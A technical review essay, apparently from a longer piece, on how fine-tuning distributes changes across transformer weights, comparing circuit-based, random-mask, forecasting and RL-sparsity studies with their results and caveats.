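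A transformer has far more of this freedom because all its blocks add to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 10 adds a vector p that pushes the answer towards "Rome", and a developer wants q instead, which pushes it towards "Paris". Training can change layer 10 to add q, or it can leave layer 10 as it is and make layer 20 add q − p, so that the total is still q.

This freedom has limits. The input to layer 20 must contain enough information to determine when the correction applies, and layers 11 to 19 have already received p and may have used it. A late correction might fix the answer to a direct question about the city but not to a question about which language people speak there. Still, this freedom may partly explain why causal tracing didn't help Hase and colleagues choose where to edit facts.

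### The best possible edit at randomly chosen heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much a successful edit reveals about where a behaviour is located, using truthfulness as the behaviour. They used Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A second model graded each answer for truth and for informativeness, since a model can be truthful without being useful if it dodges every question. The main score was the product of the two grades.

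They began with an existing method called inference-time intervention. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model generated its answers, they added a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector pointed from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.

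With this edit, the 16 selected heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But the probes and the vectors came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tended to get a poor vector. The random heads might therefore have failed because their vectors were poor, even if they were suitable places to edit.

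Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each location. They took pairs of true and false answers to the same question and trained the model to favour the true one, up to a set limit. The trained part was a rank-1 LoRA on each layer's attention output matrix, which they wrote in a form that can be confined to particular heads:

edited stream = unedited stream + (a · o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

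Here o is the output of all the heads in the layer, joined end to end, and W_h is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h. Training adjusts a and b. The product a · o determines how strongly the edit acts at the current token, and b_h determines what the edit adds through head h.

The best edit at the 16 probed heads worked about as well as training every head. The best edits at random sets of heads often worked just as well, although these same sets had looked useless before. Wang and Veitch then tried editing single heads, using 24 drawn at random. Five of them each matched the result of training every head, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that rate held across the model, about 200 heads would each be enough alone, although a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

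This supports Hase and colleagues' objection to using edits to validate a localization. Edits at random heads succeed about as often as edits at probed heads, so success at the probed heads is little evidence that truthfulness is located there.

The equation makes the result a little less surprising, because confining the edit restricts b but not a. An edit "at" one head can still draw on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer, and it also changes parts of the output matrix that belong to other heads. The restriction applies to what the edit can write, which has to lie within 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The experiment shows that many of these restrictions are harmless, but it doesn't show that training one head's own weights would be enough.

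The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on a multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers and ignores what the model would write. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows", but they don't treat the result as rigorous evidence. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model. Becoming more truthful on these questions may take only a general shift towards caution, which many heads could produce.

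### Training weights picked at random

Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times higher for a single head than for all heads together. An even larger increase explains why an earlier experiment with randomly chosen weights worked. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) picked individual weights at random from the query and value matrices and froze everything else. They fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, on 11 language tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Average scores were as follows.

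| Model | All weights | LoRA | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 62.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT-13B | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

The LoRAs trained a number of weights equal to between 0.05% and 0.24% of the model's total. The largest model lost less than a point when training was limited to 0.001% of its weights, or about 130,000. The smallest model lost more than five points at the same percentage, which was only about 1,250 weights.

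Earlier researchers had mostly used random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang got better results because they tuned the learning rate separately for each mask size. For full fine-tuning of OPT-13B, the best rates were between 0.000001 and 0.00001. With 0.001% of the weights, the best rate on nine of the 11 tasks was 0.1, which would normally wreck a model. They found that the loss curves less sharply when fewer weights can move, so training can take large steps safely. It also needs large steps because the solutions are further away. For example, in the small network above, gradient descent travels about 1.4 to raise y to 12 when both weights can move, but 3 when only w2 can.

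This matters for every random control in this field. If a researcher tunes the learning rate for the located weights and reuses it for the random ones, the random set may fail only because its weights didn't move far enough. Panigrahi and colleagues found that random sets did much worse than an optimized mask, which is compatible with this result for a similar reason. Their random weights took their values from a full fine-tuning run, in which all the weights were trained together, so the random set was never trained to produce the change on its own.

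But the result can depend on how the selected weights are arranged. When Xu and Zhang trained 0.001% of OPT-13B's weights, the average score fell from 75.2 with scattered entries to 71.5 with whole columns of the weight matrices. Scattered weights can affect more of a matrix's inputs and outputs than a few columns can. A set chosen because of a mechanism is usually concentrated in a few components, so it may start at a disadvantage to scattered weights. Comparing it with equally concentrated random sets would separate the effect of its location from the effect of concentration.

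### Few numbers to adjust, but not few weights

An older idea, intrinsic dimension, helps explain why random choices work. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models through a bottleneck:

θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, v is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over the whole model. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning (76.5% if full fine-tuning scores 85%). For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, training 207 numbers was enough to reach this target on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The intrinsic dimension fell during pretraining, tended to be lower in larger models, and was higher for harder tasks. Roughly, an easy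 task puts a few hundred constraints on the weights and leaves all the other directions free, so a random set of directions is likely to contain a solution.

However, each of the 207 numbers affects weights throughout the model. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent adjustments a task needs, and a low one doesn't mean that changing a few weights is enough. Random masking tests more directly whether a few weights are enough.

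In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank LoRA until all the adapted matrices in the model shared 13 trainable numbers. Training these with reinforcement learning (RL) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas the reward in RL depends only on whether the answer is right.

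### Random subsets in reinforcement learning

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the random-mask experiment with RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, and trained a separate model with each. Nearly all of the models matched or beat full fine-tuning on mathematical problems and a name-sorting task. Any two masks shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. Training only the first or the last layer did worse than training with a random mask.

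Performance held up fairly well down to 0.05% of the weights and collapsed at around 0.01%. Adewuyi and colleagues say the redundancy arises because each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, and only a few directions in weight space affect those probabilities much. On the sorting task, they estimated about 44 such directions. But 0.01% of the smaller model is still about 49,000 weights, far more than 44, so the explanation doesn't account for where the collapse occurs.

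The explanation also assumes that no single weight dominates any of the important directions, and the first two views disagree about this. If a mechanism depends evenly on millions of weights, a random 1% will include enough of them. But a random mask will miss most of the important weights if a behaviour depends heavily on a few thousand particular ones, and in that case knowing the mechanism should help. The success of random masks suggests that, for these tasks in these small models, the mechanisms depend on many weights.

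*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers another possible reason why so many sets suffice. It found that RL improves mathematical reasoning mainly by reordering tokens the model already favours, at a small number of points where the model is uncertain. An update that only has to change a few close choices between tokens doesn't need to build a new ability, and many different sets of weights could change those choices.

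Separate training runs also seem to change the weights in different ways in practice. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that different developers had trained from the same base model with RL on mathematics. In nearly every layer, the two weight changes were almost perpendicular. That alone is weak evidence, since two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The results of merging the models are more informative. Every standard merging method turned the RL pairs into models that scored below their two parents' average on GSM8K, while the same methods improved a pair of models trained with SFT.

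In the three-weight network, one solution is w1 = 4 and w2 = 3, and another is w1 = 2 and w2 = 6. Both give y = 12, but their average, w1 = 3 and w2 = 4.5, gives 13.5. So even when many sets of weights produce the same change, a combination of weights from different sets may not.

### Adding noise to a model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) didn't train the model, but added small random noise to all of its weights and checked whether it got better at a task. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that helped grew with model size. They then drew 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined the answers of those 50 models by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard RL methods that used the same amount of computation for training, although each answer takes far more computation because all 50 models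 have to run.

Much of the gain from adding random noise to a model's weights, selecting the best versions and letting them vote may have little to do with the weights, so it may be weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, used this method to raise OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to just one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the gain, whichever component they chose. They then left the weights unchanged and added fixed random numbers to the model's final token scores, again selecting the best versions and letting them vote, which reached 90.7%. A plain majority vote over ordinary samples from the unchanged model reached 92.1%.

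A model can therefore improve a great deal on this task without changing any weights, so the task can't show which weights have to change. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that useful solutions lie close to the pretrained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test without voting on 18 models, which tried 300 random changes per model and kept the 20 that scored best on GSM8K problems. On new problems, some of these changes still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did, so most of the apparent improvements were luck.

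### Enough is not the same as best

Someone who favours locate-then-tune can accept nearly all of this evidence, because it shows that sufficient sets of weights are common, not that they are equally good. In the three-weight network, changing either w1 or w2 is sufficient, but the wiring is still a good reason to prefer w2.

Most of these experiments measured only the task they trained on. Adewuyi and colleagues didn't test whether their models forgot other things, but they suspect that random masks cause more forgetting than ordinary RL, because a random choice can include weights that other abilities depend on. They also saw training collapse more often with random masks. Gan and Isola tested other tasks and found that the random changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. This is what one would expect if many different weight changes can produce the same improvement,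 but each alters different weights that other tasks also use. Nur'aini and colleagues' result on a smaller model is also consistent with this, since training random heads harmed other abilities more than training the circuit heads did.

The tests also often fail to separate a good choice of weights from a poor one. On one of Xu and Zhang's 11 tasks, which asks what a pronoun refers to, most methods scored about 63.5% at every model size. A model would get the same score by always giving the more common answer, so these scores probably can't be used to compare the methods. On GSM8K, by contrast, the model can score high before any training. Under a different test set-up that Morris and colleagues also report, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 88.2%, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it only to 91.7%. With only 3.5 points to gain, almost any update could look competitive.

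The gap between training a few parameters and full fine-tuning grows when a task demands more. With 1,000 training examples, OPT-1.3B did slightly better on a reading-comprehension task after training a random 0.01% of its weights than after full fine-tuning. When Xu and Zhang used all 27,300 examples, full fine-tuning reached 81.2% and training the random 0.01% reached only 74.5%. They warn that random masking may work poorly on complex tasks. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern on six mathematical benchmarks. With 196 trainable numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved 87% of the average gain from full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had more to gain, achieved only 29%.

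These comparisons vary how much a model can adjust but not where, so they don't show that a located set would beat a random one on hard tasks. They do suggest looking for a difference on a demanding task, with a budget so tight that most random sets fail. The experiment would also need to tune the learning rate separately for each set and measure damage to other abilities. Redundancy makes the choice of weights more important in one respect. If w1 were the only weight that could change y, the damage to z would be unavoidable unless w3 changed too, and someone who knew the wiring could only predict it. Because w2 can also change y, someone who knows the wiring can avoid the damage by changing w2 instead.

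## The view that mechanisms move during training and must be forecast

Someone who knows the wiring of the three-weight network can safely choose w2, because training changes the weights but not the wiring. In a transformer, training can change the mechanism itself, because the weights determine which connections through the residual stream matter for a task. After training, the model may do the same task with different components.

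Chen and colleagues argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026) that a model's mechanisms usually move during training. Suppose a researcher finds that a model does a task with components B1 and B2, so trains those two and freezes the rest. If unrestricted training would have shifted the task to A1 and A2, the researcher has frozen the components that the trained model would have used. A circuit found before training would then be out of date as soon as training starts. Unlike people who hold the redundancy view, Chen and colleagues think some sets of weights are better to train than others, but they don't expect the current circuit to show which.

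### Measuring how far a circuit moves

Chen and colleagues count each weight matrix as a separate component, with four in every attention head and two in every MLP layer. An edge connects two components, and activation patching measures how much it matters:

effect of an edge = |output with the edge patched − ordinary output|

**Circuit distance** adds up how much these effects change:

circuit distance = sum over all edges of |effect after training − effect before training|

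They also divide by the largest range of effects on the task to make tasks comparable. The measure doesn't distinguish movement from strengthening. For example, three edges might have effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If training doubles them all, the distance is 0.3, although the circuit uses the same edges as before. If training changes them to 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the largest effect has moved to a different edge, and the distance is 0.4. A large circuit distance is therefore compatible with the view that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms.

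**Circuit stability** measures how far the circuit depends on the examples used to find it. Chen and colleagues draw two random samples, each with 20% of the task's data, find a circuit with each, and rank all the edges by their effects:

circuit stability = average rank correlation between the two circuits

A value of 1 means the edges are in the same order in both samples, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. They follow *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) in treating low stability as a sign that the model hasn't finished learning the mechanism.

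**Circuit conflict** measures interference between two tasks. In their example, a component that serves both sports and geography may receive gradients that pull it in opposite directions. They patch in both directions to find out whether a component needs all of its inputs or only one. They then write each task's circuit as a list of logical clauses, and a solver looks for the smallest group of clauses that can't all be true together:

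circuit conflict = min UNSAT(target circuit AND other circuit)

The measure assumes that tasks compete for the components they share. But training on one task sometimes improves another that shares its components, as when arithmetic training made Llama-7B better at tracking what each box contains.

### What moves, and on which tasks

The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 15 datasets that included arithmetic, film reviews and factual questions. In most runs, the model had to learn one target task while keeping its answers on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The loss was the sum of the losses on the two tasks. Chen and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and checked the circuits 20 times during each pass.

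Attention components generally moved more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues connect this with a distinction between skills, which depend mainly on attention, and knowledge, which depends mainly on MLPs. Induction, for example, is the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Its circuit included 75% of the model's attention components and 6% of its MLP components. The circuit for zsRE, a set of factual questions, included 37% of the attention components and 56% of the MLP components. Circuit distances in Mistral-7B, in units of 0.00001, were as follows.

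| Task | Type | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Skill | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | Skill | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | Knowledge | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE | Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Fine-tuning changed Mistral's circuits even on examples it already answered correctly. For three tasks, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 500 such examples. Attention distances were still between 0.80 and 1.07, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 on tasks the model initially did badly on. (On one of the three, choosing the right pronoun, the MLPs moved slightly more than attention.) Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, so the circuits changed without any benefit to the task. A component's appearance in the new circuit therefore doesn't show that training required it.

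Some of the apparent movement may be measurement error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuit discovery gives unstable results even on a fixed model. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), rewording the prompts can also produce a substantially different circuit. Circuit distance starts at zero only because the original model's circuit is compared with itself. Two circuits found in that model with different samples would already be some distance apart, and that distance would be a better baseline. The correction would probably matter most for attention, because on arithmetic the rankings from two samples had a correlation of only 0.45 for attention edges, against 0.66 for MLP edges.

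Chen and colleagues checked whether small samples explain the movement. When they increased one task's training set from 500 to 100,000 examples, the stability of its attention circuit rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but the distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50. Sampling noise therefore probably doesn't explain all of the movement.

Other groups have also seen circuits change, but not move entirely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for circuits after ordinary LoRA training and found ones about half as large as those in the original models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits through pretraining and found that the overall algorithm often stayed the same while individual components changed. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) found that a version of Llama fine-tuned for computer security still used Llama's original route for classifying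 PowerShell scripts.

The most detailed evidence against migration comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which examines why chat models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs on the same question without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Gupta, Zhang and Jin then copied the query and output weights of the most important heads from base models into the fine-tuned versions of those models. This should have weakened the behaviour if fine-tuning had built it into those weights, but the behaviour hardly changed.

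The last stage of RL did, however, make Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B more responsive to hints. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the versions of each model from before and after this stage, in the six layers just below the heads that read the hint. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved each version's responsiveness 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Swapping the patterns in six random layers had much less effect once the layers of the known circuit were excluded.

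The heads found in the base model were still the right ones, but much of the change in behaviour originated below them. This doesn't identify which weights changed, because attention patterns in the six layers also depend on weights in earlier layers. A circuit can therefore remain accurate throughout training and still be a poor guide to where to train.

### Training the old circuit

To test whether an old circuit helps, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways. They trained all of the weights, only the 800 components in the original circuit (roughly a fifth of the total), or 800 random components with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices.

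On arithmetic, training the circuit worked clearly better than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random components. Chen and colleagues suggest that restricted training does well simply because fewer weights are easier to optimize.

They also varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000 and report the best results for circuits of 3,000 to 3,500. They think these larger circuits include components that matter little at first but become important later. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for circuits and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random sets. Circuits of this size also contain nearly 80% of all components, so few remain frozen.

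Accuracy on OpenBookQA, which the model was supposed to retain, was between 0.24 and 0.27 in all of these runs. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. This part of the experiment can hardly show which choice of weights protects other abilities.

If attention circuits move and MLP circuits mostly don't, locate-then-tune should work better for knowledge than for skills. Chen and colleagues tested this with unlearning, training a model to lose either the biology knowledge tested by the WMDP-Bio dataset or the induction skill. In the table, forgetting is one minus accuracy on the removed material, and retention is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

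| Removed | Weights trained | Forgetting | Retention | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

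The circuit outperformed random components by 0.020 on biology and 0.003 on induction. Chen and colleagues conclude that locate-then-tune has a good reputation because of the kind of task people have tried it on. Most studies edit or remove facts, and the circuits for facts happen to stay in place.

A difference of 0.020, with one dataset of each type, is limited evidence for that claim. Experiments in which researchers choose where a model stores a fact can test the idea more directly.

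Restricted training also moved the circuits further than full training did. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that freezing the wrong components disrupts learning. But the restricted runs also forgot more, so the extra movement did no obvious harm. If a model can do a task in many ways, training will use another route when the usual one is frozen, as the redundancy view predicts.

Redundancy could also explain why circuits and random components performed equally well. A further experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the result, and used that later circuit to choose which components of the original model to train. This choice gave substantially better accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. It should have had no advantage if any set of components of this size would do.

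This is the best evidence in the paper that the right components exist and that the old circuit does not include them, although it covers only one task. Both this experiment and the CircuitLoRA method of Wang and colleagues require a full fine-tuning run before they can choose anything. A predictive method would have to identify the later circuit without that run.

### Forecasting the circuit from a short trial run

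In August 2026, three of the six authors proposed a way to do this in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. Chen and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on 1% of the training data, for a single pass, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This trial run shows the direction in which training pushes the weights. The method then estimates what each component's attribution score would be if the weights kept moving that way.

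Let E(θ) be a component's attribution score when the model has weights θ. As before, it is the difference between the component's activations on two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the score of interest. Both factors depend on the weights, so E changes during training. Let θ′ be the weights after the trial run, Δθ = θ′ − θ the small change it made, and S(θ) the gradient of E with respect to the weights. A first-order expansion gives the score after the trial run:

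E(θ′) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · Δθ

The full run goes much further, so Chen and colleagues multiply the step by a factor K. The gradient S also changes along the way, and they take the average of its values at the two ends:

forecast = E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Suppose component A's score rises from 0.10 to 0.12 during the trial run, while B's rises from 0.50 to 0.502. If S stays constant and K is 50, the forecast for A is 0.10 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.1, and the forecast for B is 0.50 + 50 × 0.002 = 0.6. A therefore has the higher forecast, even though it is currently much less important than B, because its importance is growing faster.

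Nobody knows the right K in advance, so the method draws ten values from a plausible range and averages the forecasts. It also replaces a compute-intensive second derivative with the difference between the gradients before and after the trial run. The calculation assumes that training continues in a straight line, but real training can change direction.

Chen and colleagues use the ranking in two ways. At the neuron level, they train the 20% of weights with the highest forecasts, about 1.4 billion in Mistral-7B, and freeze the rest. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, not an entry in the MLP's wide vector. At the component level, they put a LoRA on every matrix and give higher ranks to the matrices with higher forecasts, with ranks from 1 to 32 and an average of 8.

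To isolate what each part of the method contributes, they ran an ablation study comparing the forecast with full fine-tuning, a random choice, a static choice based on the original model, and a choice based on attribution scores after the trial run but without extrapolation. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Basis for the choice | Arithmetic, single weights | Arithmetic, adapters | Logic, single weights | Logic, adapters |
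|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 15.66 | 71.83 | 69.27 | 99.73 |
| Random | 43.77 | 76.41 | 88.31 | 99.64 |
| Original model | 55.83 | 83.52 | 87.49 | 99.75 |
| Trial run | 87.16 | 99.60 | 92.76 | 99.96 |
| Forecast | 98.79 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 100.00 |

The forecast scored highest in every column. On arithmetic, it beat random selection by 55 points with single weights and 24 points with adapters, a far larger lead than in any random-controlled comparison of circuits found earlier. The method also performed best on LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, on problems with five or six operations.

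### What the forecast knows

Most of the gain on arithmetic comes from the trial run. With single weights, the trial run adds 31 points over the static choice, and the extrapolation adds another 12. With adapters, the trial run adds 16 points and the extrapolation only 0.4. Extrapolation is more useful on harder problems. As the numbers grew to seven digits and the calculations to six operations, accuracy fell steeply for the static and trial-run choices but much less for the forecast.

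It is less clear that the trial run helps by revealing the future circuit. On four other tasks, Chen and colleagues compared each method's 50 highest-ranked components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. The static choice matched 18% to 24% of them and the trial run 18% to 22%, so the trial run was no better at identifying the later circuit on these tasks. The forecast matched more, 28% to 36%, but still missed about two-thirds of the later components.

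The current circuit also contributes very little to the forecast. Chen and colleagues found that even for the highest-ranked components, E(θ) is at least ten times smaller than the term that depends on K. The method therefore ranks components mostly by how fast training changes their attribution scores. The ranking relies partly on knowledge of the mechanism, since the scores measure how components affect the answer when the prompt changes. But it also relies on information about the gradient of the training loss, which someone could obtain without studying any mechanism.

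A fairly simple control could separate the two by keeping the same trial run but choosing the weights by the size of their training gradients, without any patching. None of the comparisons does quite this. The closest is WAGLE, a gradient-based unlearning method, which scored 66.39% on arithmetic, well below the 87.16% for attribution scores after the trial run. Patching may therefore add something, but WAGLE also had no trial run. Chen and colleagues' May paper had already suggested that gradients contain information about where circuits will move. In their arithmetic tests, gradient-based localization methods led to less circuit movement, although accuracy was almost the same.

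The trial run's effect is surprising because the run is so small. It uses only 100 of the 10,000 training examples in each arithmetic dataset, at a learning rate of 0.0000001. The weights can barely have moved, yet attribution scores from the resulting model led to a much better choice than scores from the original. This result in particular needs a replication.

On one task, a trial run with 1% of the data predicted the later circuit better than runs with 10% or 20%. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) studied the related problem of predicting a model's final score from a short run. They point out that a longer run contains all the information in a shorter one, so an ideal predictor can't do worse with it. The worse forecast from longer runs therefore probably comes from Chen and colleagues' formula, which relies on an expansion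 that holds only for small steps.

Luo and colleagues also expect that some tasks can be predicted from information available before training, and others only from a trial run. Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Static and trial-run choices scored within a point of each other on language understanding, but their scores were far apart on arithmetic.

The forecast also uses some hindsight. Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by comparing forecasts with the fully fine-tuned model. They later trained a small predictor to choose K, but its training target also came from a fully fine-tuned model. This may not matter much in practice, because on arithmetic, values of K between about 25 and 77 all gave accuracy above 99%.

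### A weak baseline and an odd kind of arithmetic

In the arithmetic task, the model answers a question such as "What is 80 plus 29?" by picking a letter from seven options. Some options are nonsense ("dnfidlg") or numbers of the wrong size, which makes the task easier than it sounds. Full fine-tuning scored 15.66% and guessing would score about 14%, so the fully fine-tuned model had learned almost nothing about which letter to pick. Adapters reach 100% on the same task, so a sound baseline should do much better. Every method used the same learning rate and three passes through the data. Xu and Zhang found that the best rate depends heavily on how many weights can change, so some of the gaps may come from a rate that suits one method better than another.

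Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was near zero on both arithmetic and logic. This is worse than guessing, especially on logic, where the only answers are "True" and "False", so the model was evidently not answering in the required form. Part of what it learned in fine-tuning was therefore the answer format, and these tasks may not show how a model acquires a skill it lacks.

Even this one group's results are too mixed to say simply that static circuits fail on skills. In the May paper, the old circuit did no better than random components on arithmetic. In the August experiments, the static choice beat the random one on arithmetic by 12 points with single weights and 7 with adapters, but lost by 0.8 points on logic with single weights. The two papers define components differently, use different arithmetic questions and train on different combinations of tasks, any of which could explain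 the difference.

There are other reasons for caution. The language understanding scores are exactly ten points higher in the ablation study than in the paper's main comparison with other published methods (96.31% and 86.31% for single weights, 97.55% and 87.55% for adapters), so at least one set must be wrong. Nearly all the tasks have single-token answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A chat model writes hundreds of tokens, and different components may matter at different points in the answer. The August paper's three authors all worked on the May paper too, and no other group seems to have published a test of the forecasting formula.

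### Tests by other groups

In *RESCUE*, a separate group, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), showed that a map found before training can help with long answers. They looked for the parts of a model that cause its mistakes in mathematics. With the weights frozen, they learned a mask that switches off some rows of the MLP matrices. They first rewarded masks that raised the probability of corrected solutions while leaving the model's correct answers intact. They then let the masked model write its own solutions and adjusted the mask according to how good these were. Finally, they removed the mask and trained only the rows it had switched off, about 1.5% of the total.

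Qwen3-8B improved from 80% to 91% on GSM8K, compared with 88% for LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 73% to 77%, while LoRA reduced it to 50%. A drop that large suggests the LoRA run was badly set up, so the Qwen comparison is more informative.

This result suggests that a map made before training can be useful for skills. But the mask differs from an ordinary circuit, which shows how the model produces its current answers. Liu and colleagues searched for rows that hinder the desired answers, using the gradient of a loss on those answers. Like Chen and colleagues' trial run, this gives the search information about the target of training. Liu and colleagues also searched only the MLPs, where Chen and colleagues expect circuits to move least.

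It isn't clear how much the location itself mattered. Switching off the chosen rows corrected far more errors than switching off random ones, but Liu and colleagues didn't train the random rows. Nur'aini and colleagues found that random sets of attention heads can do well once trained, even if they look useless in a knock-out test.

It may also be possible to predict where training will work without finding a circuit. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B several kinds of new material, including made-up words, facts and procedures. Because the material was new, the model had no finished circuit for it. They put LoRAs either on all the layers or on a quarter of them, at the beginning, middle or end of the network.

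The best layers for adapters depended on what the model was learning. For made-up words, adapters in the early layers reached 97.2% on direct questions and paraphrases, close to the 99.7% for adapters in all layers. They also more often avoided using the word where it didn't belong (68.0% against 39.7%), but did much worse when the model had to use the word in new ways (about 41% against 85%). Among adapters restricted to some layers, those in late layers were best for facts and those in middle layers were best for transferring a procedure to new cases. Most of these patterns recurred in five model families.

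Ramnauth and Scassellati's result is coarse, since a quarter of the layers still contains many weights. But once someone has measured where each kind of learning works best, applying the rule to a new word or fact requires no patching or trial run. A forecast of the future circuit should at least have to predict better than this rule.

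## The view that the training method, more than the task, decides which weights move

Ramnauth and Scassellati could choose layers from the kind of material a model had to learn, without looking at its mechanisms. People who hold the fourth view think that even the task has little effect on which weights fine-tuning changes. They think the changes depend mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes, on the optimizer, and on how the pretrained weights are arranged. If they are right, RL on mathematics and RL on code should change similar weights when they start from the same model, while SFT and RL on the same mathematics should change different ones.

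This is a claim about the changed set, not about which weights are sufficient, necessary or best.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues took open models whose developers had released versions from before and after RL, and counted the weights that differed by more than 0.00001. RL had left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The pattern held for seven training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which they count as RL and which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Even more than 8,000 steps of RL left 86.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged.

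RL changes a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix of every layer, except for the small normalization weights, which hardly change. Because the changed weights don't cluster, they don't identify a circuit.

The changed weights are not random either. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs and measured what share of each run's changed weights the other run also changed. Each pair has two figures because the runs can change different numbers of weights.

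| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

Training only the changed weights with DPO gave an average score of 41.9%, against 40.3% for full fine-tuning. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the scores were 72.2% and 69.8%. Training the changed weights alone was therefore enough to match full fine-tuning, but the experiments didn't include an equally large random set of weights for comparison.

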